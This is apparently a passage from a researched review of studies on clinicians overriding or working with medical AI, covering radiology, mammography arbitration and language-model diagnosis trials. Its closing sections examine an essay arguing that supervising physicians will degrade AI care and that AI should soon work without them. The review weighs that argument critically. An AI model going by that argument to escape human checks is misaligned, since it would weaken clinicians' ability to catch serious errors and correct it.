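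The radiologists may have believed the figures but thought each disputed scan was an exception. They may also have doubted a comparison based on 75 scans, or overridden the AI for reasons unrelated to confidence. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It had only eight participants, and it introduced the feedback and changed when they saw the AI's answer at the same time.

Pooling the radiologists' answers helped, so they seem to have made somewhat different mistakes. In the first study, a majority vote of the eight assisted radiologists was right on 73.3% of scans, better than the AI. In the second, the majority vote was right on 75.0%, about the same as the AI.

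*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) found the same ranking among 11 radiologists. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to each possible answer, was 69.8% alone and 74.3% with a model's help, while the model alone scored 82.4%. When the model instead received the radiologists' input, it scored 84.1%. The radiologists apparently had useful information to add, but they did not improve on the model's accuracy when they made the final decision themselves.

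### Rejected AI findings in hospital practice

In these experiments, a radiologist's answer had no effect on a patient's treatment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) instead examines routine care at a large academic health system. It covers 117,063 CT scans that 389 radiologists signed between 2012 and 2024. The patients had a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The hospitals introduced an AI tool between 2019 and 2022, and its predictions were available for 53,880 of the scans. If the AI detected a clot, the software showed the radiologist an orange alert and moved the scan to the top of the queue.

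Radiologists disagreed with the AI on only 3.3% of scans, but most patients had no clot, and normal scans are easy to agree on. The average radiologist rejected about 3% of the AI's negative findings and 16% of its positive ones.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year after the rollout and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly leveled off. They may have learned from their patients' outcomes that the AI was usually right, in which case the early rejections were automation neglect, which lessened with experience. They may also have developed automation bias and stopped checking the alerts carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may have encouraged agreement with the AI to reduce missed clots and legal liability. Each of these would reduce rejections, but learning would have made the radiologists more accurate, while automation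 bias could have made them less accurate.

Radiologists varied widely in how often they rejected the AI's positive findings. The radiologist at the 95th percentile rejected about 65% of them soon after the rollout, 30% by the second year and 50% by the fifth. The median radiologist's rate fell from about 20% to zero. Chance probably accounts for some of this spread. A typical radiologist read about five of these scans a month, which implies only six or seven positive AI findings a year. Rejecting three of those would put a radiologist's rate near 50%.

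Experience was not clearly linked to rejection. Radiologists who had left medical school at least 21 years earlier accepted 80.6% of positive findings, while those with 6 to 10 years' experience accepted 87.2%, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues note that experience did not reliably predict who benefited from AI in the chest X-ray experiment either.

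As an indication of attention to the AI's evidence, the software recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the image that had triggered an alert. Those who did so least often, for about 8% of alerts, rejected 19% of positive findings, as did those who did so most often, for about 45% of alerts. A group in between, who did so for 26% of alerts, rejected only 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists bypassed the AI while others examined its evidence and found reasons to disagree. Overconfidence would fit those who bypassed the AI better than those who examined its evidence, but the study did not measure confidence.

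### Why the follow-up scans cannot settle who was right

Some patients with disputed findings had a second scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had rejected a positive AI finding, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 65.4% of the second scans showed no clot and 30.8% showed one. When the radiologist alone had diagnosed a clot, both found none on 54.2% of the second scans. These results do not necessarily mean that the radiologists were right about most of the AI findings they rejected, or wrong about most of the clots that they alone diagnosed.

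However, only 1,375 of the 35,896 patients (3.8%) had a second scan. The paper's percentages and test statistics imply that only 26 of these patients had a rejected AI finding and 48 had a clot that only the radiologist had diagnosed. The rescanned patients were also not a random sample. Doctors may have ordered another scan because a patient got worse or the first result seemed doubtful. If most patients with wrongly rejected findings recovered without another scan, or died before having one, they would be missing from the comparison.

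A second scan also shows the patient's condition on a later day. Doctors usually prescribe blood thinners once a radiologist diagnoses an embolism, so a real clot may be gone by the second scan. Among rescanned patients in whom the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one on the second scan only 36.1% of the time. When the radiologist rejected the AI's finding of a clot, the patient may have had none at first and developed one later.

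Finally, the same AI analyzed the second scan, and the radiologists who read it could see the AI's output. If both missed a small clot, the study recorded agreement that there was none. The share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% before the AI to 5.1% after it, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and a much larger share of emergency patients. A better test would have independent specialists reread the disputed first scans without knowing what the radiologist or the AI had concluded.

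## Breast-screening readers who overrule AI recalls

A real breast cancer tends to cause symptoms or appear on a later mammogram, so follow-up often shows whether a radiologist was right to reject an AI's finding of cancer. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used these outcomes to count the gains and losses from overruling a modern AI system made by Google.

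The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Under double reading, two trained readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, in which a panel makes the final decision. Some centers also send cases to arbitration when both readers want a recall.

Double reading still misses some cancers. Doctors diagnose interval cancers from symptoms after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. Next-round cancers are found at the next screening. Some, but not all, of these cancers were already visible on the earlier mammogram.

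The researchers took mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centers, mostly from 2016. They removed cases the AI could not process, such as women with implants, which left 45,602 women. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 723 of them within 39 months of the mammogram. The study compared the decisions two human readers had made at the time with an arrangement that kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with the AI.

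Each center's usual rules determined which cases went to arbitration. Working in pairs, 22 accredited readers with an average of 13.5 years' experience reviewed 8,732 cases. They looked at the current mammogram and any earlier ones, then saw the original readers' notes. In the AI arrangement, they saw the first reader's notes and boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, but no measure of the AI's confidence. Their decisions did not affect anyone's care.

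Most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers disappeared at arbitration. Before arbitration, at least one reader flagged 65.4% of the cancers in the AI arrangement, compared with 55.7% for two human readers. After arbitration, the two arrangements performed about equally well. With the AI, readers recalled 49.2% of the women with cancer, compared with 48.0% under ordinary double reading. (Both figures are low because they include cancers that nobody found at the original screening.) The AI arrangement needed an estimated 40% less reading time.

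### How many false recalls is a cancer worth?

Warren and colleagues counted a woman as recalled before arbitration if either the AI or the first human reader marked her for recall. By that standard, the AI arrangement correctly cleared 88.2% of the 44,879 women without cancer. Arbitration raised this to 96.8%, sparing about 3,860 women a false recall. It also reduced the share of cancers recalled from 65.4% to 49.2%, taking about 117 women with cancer off the recall list. The panels therefore avoided about 33 false recalls for each woman with cancer they took off the list. The ratio was about 30 to 1 at one center and 35 to 1 at the other.

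The baseline for this ratio is recall by either reader, not the AI alone. The human first reader, but not the AI, had flagged 24 of the 117 lost cancers. Recalling everyone either reader flagged would also have sent about one woman in eight for further tests, compared with one in 26 after arbitration. Comparing the final decisions with the AI alone requires the AI's own sensitivity, the share of cancers it recalled. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) puts this at about 61% for the same two centers.

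| Comparison | False recalls avoided | Cancers no longer recalled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration after the AI and one human reader | 3,860 | 117 | 33 to 1 |
| Arbitration after two human readers | 2,330 | 56 | 42 to 1 |
| Overruled AI recalls only | 2,307 | 93 | 25 to 1 |
| Final decisions in the AI arrangement, against the AI alone | 1,690 | 85 | 20 to 1 |

If missing a cancer and recalling a woman without cancer counted as equally bad errors, the readers' overrides would be an obvious success. The readers overruled 2,400 AI recalls, and 96% of those women had no cancer. They overruled 74% of the AI's false recalls and about 21% of its correct ones. At those rates, overruling would have lowered accuracy only if more than about 78% of the AI's recalls had been correct, and only about 12% were.

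But missing a cancer is much worse than recalling a healthy woman. If it is 10 times as bad, the 117 lost cancers are equivalent to 1,170 false recalls, and arbitration has a net benefit equivalent to avoiding 2,690 false recalls. If it is 50 times as bad, the lost cancers are equivalent to 5,850 false recalls, and arbitration does net harm. At 25 times, arbitration is still better than recalling every woman either reader flagged, but the AI alone would have done better than the AI, the first reader and the panel together.

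No single value is correct for every screening program. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* notes that the number of false recalls considered acceptable for one extra cancer varies and recall rates differ widely between countries. False recalls cause anxiety, cost money and may put women off later screening. The harm to weigh against them is delayed diagnosis rather than cancer that was never found, since doctors diagnosed all 117 of these women within 39 months.

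The ratio is also an average, so it can look good even when some of the overrides are bad. Suppose that easy decisions accounted for 3,000 of the 3,860 avoided false recalls and missed 30 cancers, a ratio of 100 to 1. The other decisions would then have avoided 860 false recalls and missed 87 cancers, a ratio of about 10 to 1. If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as a false recall, the panels should keep making the easy decisions and stop making the others, even though arbitration as a whole looks worthwhile.

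### The cancers that the AI had recalled

Most of the 93 cancers whose AI recalls the panels overruled were hard to find. The original screening had detected only 13 of them, while 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers.

The study's figures imply that the AI had recalled about 105 women with interval or next-round cancers. The panels overruled 80 of those recalls (76%), and 74% of its recalls of women without cancer. For these harder cancers, the panels were no better than chance at telling the AI's correct recalls from its false alarms. They did far better with cancers that the original screening had detected, overruling only about 4% of the AI's correct recalls. That contrast is partly due to the definitions, since interval and next-round cancers are ones that earlier human readers had not caught.

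Xi and Golden (2026) write in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Google's account of the research, that the panels "mistakenly overruled" correct AI decisions. They call for research on building experts' trust and explaining the AI's results. But they don't mention where the AI had placed its boxes, and those locations make many of the overrides look more reasonable.

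Warren and colleagues knew the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of them, the AI marked the wrong place. In 24, it marked only the cancer, and in 20 it marked the cancer and at least one other area. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI marked one and missed another.

In those 36 cases, the AI's recall counted as correct only because the woman had a cancer outside the area it had marked. A reader who looked at the marked area and saw no cancer there was right. Further tests might still have found the cancer, so overruling the AI may have delayed her diagnosis, but it is poor evidence that the reader was overconfident.

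Overconfidence could more plausibly explain the other 48 cases, but it isn't needed to explain them either. Leaving aside the cancers the original screening had detected, only about 3% of the women the AI recalled had cancer. A reader who was 95% sure that each of these recalls was a false alarm would have been slightly underconfident. Readers who can't tell which recalls are correct will miss most of the cancers, even if they judge their own accuracy perfectly.

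The readers had a fairly low opinion of the AI. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 said they "somewhat trusted" its information, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve said it was unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications, small calcium deposits that are often harmless. They were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87% of the 93 overruled cancers, compared with 48% of all the AI cases they arbitrated. The AI had also made an average of 1.27 false marks on each of the overruled cancers, compared with 0.52 across all women with cancer, which may have made its correct marks less convincing. The published survey results don't show whether readers wrongly thought they were more accurate than the AI.

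### What earlier mammograms added

Unlike the AI, the readers could see a woman's earlier mammograms. An area that has looked the same for years is less worrying than one that has changed. Twelve readers said the AI was unreliable when earlier images were available.

Earlier images were available for 75% of the 93 overruled cancers, compared with about half of all the AI cases that went to arbitration. Readers said the earlier images changed their decision in about two-thirds of the overruled cancers that had them, compared with 60% of all AI cases that had them. Some readers probably saw no change between the earlier and current images and wrongly took this as a sign that the woman was healthy.

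The readers were wrong in all 93 of these cases, so any evidence they relied on will look misleading. A fair test of whether the earlier images made readers less accurate overall would also count the false recalls that those images helped them avoid.

Kelly and colleagues provide indirect evidence that those gains could be large. At women's first screenings, when no earlier images are available, the AI recalled 7.1% of women and the first human reader recalled 11.8%, yet the AI found slightly more cancers. At later screenings, the AI also found more cancers than the human readers, but it recalled more women. Human readers seem to use earlier images to rule out many false alarms, as they should, but a "broken leg" exception based on those images will sometimes be wrong.

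### Panels in live screening

The readers in Warren and colleagues' study knew their decisions would not affect patients. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Sweden, two radiologists and an AI independently read mammograms from 54,991 women during routine screening. If any of them flagged a mammogram, a consensus discussion decided whether to recall the woman. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, compares the results by who flagged the mammogram.

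| Who flagged the mammogram | Women discussed | Share recalled | Share of those recalled who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25.0% |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The panels recalled women much less often when only the AI had flagged them than when only one radiologist had, but they found more cancers among them (19 compared with 9). They also gave more weight to a flag from a second radiologist than to one from the AI, although the AI's was the better sign of cancer. Dembrower and colleagues were concerned that radiologists agreed with the AI too little when it was right and too much when it was wrong. (An AI that wrongly clears a mammogram can also mislead readers, as Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation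 and AI Automation Bias*, reports.)

This is closer to algorithm aversion in the narrow sense than anything in the Google study, but the trial did not put different labels on the same mammogram. The researchers acknowledge that the AI may have flagged signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, according to *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Perhaps a few of the AI's flags were clear cancers, the panels recalled those women, and nearly all the other flags were false alarms. To find out, researchers need to know how many women later had cancer among the 1,800 whose AI flags the panels dismissed. That analysis was not yet available when the results were published.

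A study in Aberdeen has the same gap. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) used an AI to check 10,889 mammograms after ordinary double reading. It flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had not recalled. Human reviewers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers. They dismissed the other 1,290, most often because earlier images showed no notable change. Nearly two-thirds of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. Reviewers may have been quick because most flags were obviously wrong or because they had stopped looking carefully. Three-year follow-up would help to show which, but it was not yet available.

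Readers were more receptive to an AI that flagged fewer women. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes live screening in Germany, where an AI "safety net" prompted radiologists to look again at very suspicious mammograms. It did this for 1.5% of examinations, while the Aberdeen system flagged 12.4% for extra review. The radiologists accepted 48% of the 2,233 prompts they saw, leading to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about one cancer for every 11 prompts, compared with one for every 122 flags in Aberdeen. The programs differed in other ways, but this pattern suggests that readers respond to the quality of an AI's warnings rather than simply rejecting them.

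### Would an earlier diagnosis have helped?

Of the overruled cancers, 13 are the clearest losses because human readers had detected them in the original screening. But the AI may have had little to do with these mistakes. Arbitration lost a similar number of such cancers in both arrangements, about 24 with the AI and 26 with two human readers.

The 28 interval cancers had caused symptoms before the next screening, so an earlier diagnosis might have helped these women most. However, a panel can confirm an AI's recall only if the panel members can see something suspicious. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reexamined the mammograms of 119 women who later had interval cancers and, even in hindsight, saw signs of cancer in only 31%.

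Screening found the 52 next-round cancers about three years later. Whether the delay mattered depends on how fast they were growing. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a German study of 15,356 women, reports ten cancers that only the AI detected. Nine were invasive, and all nine were of a hormone-sensitive type that usually grows slowly. If the cancers missed when panels overrule the AI are similar, finding them three years earlier may bring less benefit than their number would lead readers to expect. It could also lead to treatment for some cancers that would never have caused harm.

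Other evidence is less reassuring about delayed diagnosis. Of the 11 extra cancers in Aberdeen, seven were invasive, and three of the other four were high-grade. Kelly and colleagues examined cancers that two human readers missed but a human reader and the AI would have flagged, and classed 93% of them as higher-risk. But that category included every invasive cancer, so it does not separate fast-growing cancers from slow-growing ones.

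A fall in interval cancers would be better evidence of benefit than a rise in the number detected, because extra detections may include cancers that could safely have been found later. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) describes a randomized trial of 105,934 women in which the interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with standard double reading. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was no worse by this measure, but it did not test whether the rate would fall further if panels overruled fewer of the AI's recalls.

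## Physicians working with language models, and the argument for leaving them out

A mammography AI marks the same areas on an image no matter which physician reads the image, but a chatbot built on a large language model gives answers that depend on what the user types. A physician can therefore do worse than the chatbot without rejecting its advice, because she may never have seen its best answer.

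This makes an influential trial from late 2023 harder to interpret. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4, then one of the best language models. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers themselves gave GPT-4 the same cases, it scored 92%.

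The trial used GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, so it no longer measures what current AI can do. It also doesn't show that physicians discard correct answers, although people still cite it as proof that they do.

Of the 19 points available for each case, 15 were for listing three plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each, two were for the final diagnosis, and two were for the next steps. The scores therefore don't show what share of diagnoses were right. The gap between GPT-4 and the physicians who used it is about three points out of 19. A physician who spent nine minutes on a case could lose three points by leaving out some of the evidence against her diagnoses, without overriding GPT-4.

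The physicians also wrote their own prompts, without training, and 9 of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had used a language model at most once before. The researchers refined their prompt over several rounds and gave GPT-4 each case along with the questions. A physician who asked a narrow question may have received a worse answer than the researchers did. Another may have rejected a correct answer, which would be a harmful override. The trial did not count how often either happened. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the proposed explanations as untested hypotheses, and *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause.

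### When physicians saw the model's answer

Other trials gave physicians the model's answer, which makes it easier to tell how they used it. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of an actor describing possible heart trouble and asked them four multiple-choice questions. After answering each of the first two, the physicians read a GPT-4 response that the researchers had prepared. For the other two, they could question GPT-4 themselves. They could then change their answers. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient.

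Much of the gain came from the first question, on which only 12% of physicians initially chose the right answer, aspirin and a referral to the emergency department. These physicians were clearly willing to take a machine's advice. But the trial covered a single case, and GPT-4 received a written description of the abnormality in the patient's heart tracing, while the physicians had to spot it in an image. When the researchers tried the case again in May 2024, GPT-4 sometimes recommended a less urgent option. Physicians who followed that advice just as willingly could have ended up with a wrong answer.

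Physicians also benefited from GPT-4 on questions about treatment and follow-up, such as what to do about a lung nodule found by chance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 92 physicians worked through five such cases. Those with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, while GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%. (A score of 43% isn't a failing grade, because the scale gave points for everything an expert panel thought reasonable, and nobody was likely to mention it all.)

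Assisted physicians therefore scored about as well as the model, but the scoring made this easier. Wrong answers lost no points, so a physician could add GPT-4's suggestions to her own without having to choose between them, and could follow bad advice without losing points. The comparison was also imprecise, because the researchers scored only 25 responses from GPT-4 alone. The assisted physicians could plausibly have been anywhere from 9 points worse than the model to 7 points better.

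Everett, Bunning and colleagues wanted physicians to see the model's best answer. Their 2026 trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same six cases and scoring as the diagnostic trial, in which physicians could miss that answer. The 70 clinicians pasted each case into a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the clinician's and comment on any disagreements. Some clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and others saw it afterward.

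Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using only conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87% (the abstract gives 90%, and the median was 89.5%). The difference between the AI and the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant, but the researchers scored only 30 responses from the AI alone, so the study could have missed a modest gap.

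This suggests that much of the gap in the earlier trial came from how physicians used GPT-4 rather than from a refusal to believe it. The two trials aren't directly comparable, though. Everett and colleagues recruited physicians about a year later, and only 8% of them had never used generative AI, while nearly a third of the earlier participants had little or no experience with it.

The clinicians who saw the AI's opinion second answered both before and after seeing it, so the researchers could measure how their decisions changed. The measure was the four points given for the final diagnosis and next steps. Scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. At least 49 of the 83 unchanged scores had no room to rise, because 61 of the first answers already had full marks and at most 12 of those can have fallen. An unchanged score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the clinician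 ignored the AI. Among the 85 or so cases with room to improve, scores rose in about 60%.

The 12 falls show that advice from a generally better system can also replace a good answer with a worse one. The trial did not report how often clinicians rejected a correct suggestion, so it gives neither a catch rate nor a false-override rate.

Another problem was that the AI apparently copied clinicians' answers. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers in with the case, and the AI was supposed to analyze the case independently before considering them. Everett and colleagues compared transcripts of 29 such cases with 29 in which the AI had seen no answers. The AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the first set and 3% of the second. A clinician who took this agreement as independent confirmation would be counting her own opinion twice, an error known as correlation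 neglect. Nearly all participants said that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, summarizes another trial, in which 20 internists used a Google model on 302 difficult published cases. A diagnosis counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in a list of up to ten.

| Task | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
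|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management reasoning, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Lists of possible diagnoses, Google model | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, customized GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |

In all four trials, physicians scored higher with the model than without it, and the model alone scored highest. Its lead over physicians who used it ranged from almost nothing to 16 points.

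### Newer models, older comparisons

Physicians who match GPT-4 when working with it may still fall well short of a newer model. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. On the management cases that Goh and colleagues had used, o1-preview scored a median of 89%. The earlier medians were 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 34% for physicians without it.

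o1-preview scored 97% on the diagnostic cases, but its lead over physicians was not statistically significant, because six cases are too few for a precise comparison. The large gap on the management cases may be partly due to a scoring method that rewards long answers, though it is hard to explain a doubled score by length alone.

Brodeur and colleagues also ran a test with records from 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department. Two experienced physicians and the full version of o1 read the same text and listed possible diagnoses at three stages of each patient's care. Other physicians judged the lists without knowing which were the AI's. The percentages below are the share of lists that included the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

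| Stage of care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 correctly diagnosed nine more patients than the first physician did, but at admission the difference was only two. If their errors were independent, then in cases where only one of them was right, it would have been the physician about 38% of the time at triage and 46% at admission. A physician who always stood by her own diagnosis would therefore do the most harm at triage, when the least information is available.

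These results understate what current systems can do, because newer models have replaced o1. But the study did not test physicians working with o1. It also excluded anything that wasn't text, such as how ill the patient looked. Neither the physicians nor the AI had met the patients, so neither had the private information the treating physician might have used to justify an override.

### What 106 experiments found

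The pattern in the medical trials also appears in much broader research. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments provided 370 comparisons, on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

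Vaccaro and colleagues compared such different tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of individual scores. A g of 0.5 means one group's average is half a standard deviation above the other's.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 |
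| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but when the AI was better than they were, the team did worse than the AI alone. When people were better, the team did better than either alone.

In the same set of experiments, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right in 55% of cases, the AI in 73% and the two together in 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right in 81% of cases, the AI again in 73% and the two together in 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

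A rough calculation supports them. It assumes that people's errors were independent of the AI's, and that the team was always right when both were right. On those assumptions, the bird team chose correctly in about 86% of the cases where only the person or only the AI was right, well above the 61% it would have achieved by always siding with the person. The hotel team chose correctly in about 60% of such cases, below the 69% it would have achieved by always siding with the AI. The people judging hotel reviews were therefore not only less accurate than the AI but also poor at picking which of its recommendations to reject.

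Results varied widely around the averages, and the factors the researchers examined explained only part of that variation. Comparing a team with whichever of its members did better also introduces a small bias against the team. If a person and an AI are both truly 70% accurate, luck will put one ahead in any given experiment, and a team that is also 70% accurate will tend to look worse than the winner. This bias is unlikely to account for a loss as large as 0.54, but it makes the overall figure of −0.23 look somewhat worse than it should.

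Most of these experiments predate current language models. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the same 74 papers and reports that most of the studies never told participants whether their decisions were right, which gave them little chance to learn. Teams did somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback, although this is only a tentative correlation. Hospital physicians often don't get such feedback either, so its absence may be more realistic than it seems.

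Reviews confined to medicine reach similar but less precise conclusions. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 52 clinical studies. AI could improve clinicians' performance, but clinicians and AI together rarely did as well as they could have if each had corrected the other's errors. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, perhaps because senior clinicians discount good advice, or because they have less to gain from it.

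Evidence on language models in particular is limited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies. The two that used combined scores for diagnosis and management showed an average gain of 4.9 percentage points from working with a model, but the results expected in a new setting ranged from a loss of about 32 points to a gain of 41. Physicians working with a model did not always outperform the model alone.

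### The argument that oversight makes good AI worse

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They use these findings to argue that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than physicians at the cognitive parts of medicine, even when the physicians use AI. They reject the physician Robert Wachter's prediction that patients will come to see AI-only care as medicine's "economy class."

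Two of the four have a financial interest in this conclusion. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai Health, OpenAI and other AI ventures. Their interest justifies checking the argument carefully but not dismissing it.

The essay claims that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. It predicts that the gap will widen, because AI is improving while physicians who rely on it lose skill. The essay argues that once AI is consistently better, a physician who corrects its errors will introduce more errors than she removes. Emanuel and colleagues therefore expect that by 2030 AI will be ready to do some medical work, and maybe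 much of it, without a supervising physician.

The evidence for the first claim is strong on diagnosis, at least from written cases, and Brodeur and colleagues add to it. Some of the other comparisons put the physicians at a disadvantage. In one that Medical Economics describes, Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In another, physician raters scored a Google system far above the physicians it was compared with at taking a medical history, but the patients were actors. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* points out that the physicians had to interview the actors by text chat, which they were not used to.

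One study cited in the essay did involve real patients. In a 2023 trial, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. This is better evidence than a written case, although adjusting a dose is a narrow task. The trial also had no group in which a physician checked each of the AI's adjustments, so it doesn't show whether such checks would have made the results worse.

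The essay bases its claim about oversight on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and the review of 52 clinical studies. The arithmetic of overriding supports the general idea. If a physician's catch rate and false-override rate stay fixed, so does the physician's break-even accuracy, and an improving system can pass it. But those rates can change. The clinicians who worked with the customized GPT-4 came much closer to the model's score than those in the earlier trial, although the model scored about the same in both. An average loss across past experiments doesn't show that physicians will always reduce the accuracy of a better system.

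Medical Economics reports that the essay gives two reasons why physicians would do harm. One is algorithm aversion, which it describes as strongest among highly trained experts. The research on national security professionals doesn't support this in the narrow sense of distrusting algorithms in particular, because the professionals discounted advice from people too. None of the language model trials tested for algorithm aversion by labeling the same advice in different ways, and the physicians in the chest pain study readily changed their answers.

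The other reason is deskilling, and the evidence for it includes findings on endoscopists who had become used to AI assistance. Deskilled physicians would catch fewer errors, so their oversight could well become less useful. But deskilling is hard to reconcile with aversion, because physicians who distrust an AI are unlikely to lose their skills by depending on it. The two problems could affect different physicians, or the same physicians at different times, and they would call for opposite remedies.

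The essay also draws on chess, where the best computers overtook unaided humans and, by 2017, the best teams of humans and computers. A chess computer has the entire board as input, so a human partner has no private information to add, and the game soon shows whose move was better. Medicine resembles chess only to the extent that the AI has all the relevant information that the physician has.

### What written cases leave out

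In most of the trials, the physician and the model read the same written case, just as a chess player and an engine see the same board. The physician couldn't examine the patient, so she could contribute only her medical knowledge and judgment, the areas where language models are strongest. Such trials can't show whether examining the patient makes a physician's overrides more valuable.

The "AI alone" in these trials also relied on people's earlier work. Goh and colleagues caution that clinicians had selected and summarized the case facts, and they do not recommend using a model for diagnosis without physician oversight. Even in the Boston study, the AI read notes written by emergency staff. Removing physicians from the final decision is a smaller step than removing them from the examination that produces the facts.

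There is evidence that physicians have knowledge that language models lack, even when both work from the same text. ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses* reports that, in a study of more than 2,100 cases, combining physicians' diagnoses with those of five language models gave more accurate results than either alone. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* reports a finding by Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues (2025) that physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases.

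These results count against leaving physicians out altogether, but they don't show that physicians should have the final word. Pooling combines everyone's diagnoses without letting any one physician reject the rest. A model may also use a physician's opinion better than she would use the model's, as happened with the radiologists who assessed brain tumors.

Average scores also give minor and serious errors the same weight. Suppose that an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and that 5 of its 50 errors would seriously injure the patient. A supervising physician catches 3 of those 5 errors and none of the other 45. She also overrides 30 correct recommendations, each time by ordering an unnecessary test. Accuracy falls from 95% to 92.3%, but she has still done more good than harm if preventing one serious injury outweighs the harm of 10 unnecessary tests.

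*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* cites an evaluation of 31 language models on 100 real requests for specialist advice, in which the models made recommendations that could cause severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. The models' performance on other medical tests only moderately predicted how safe they were.

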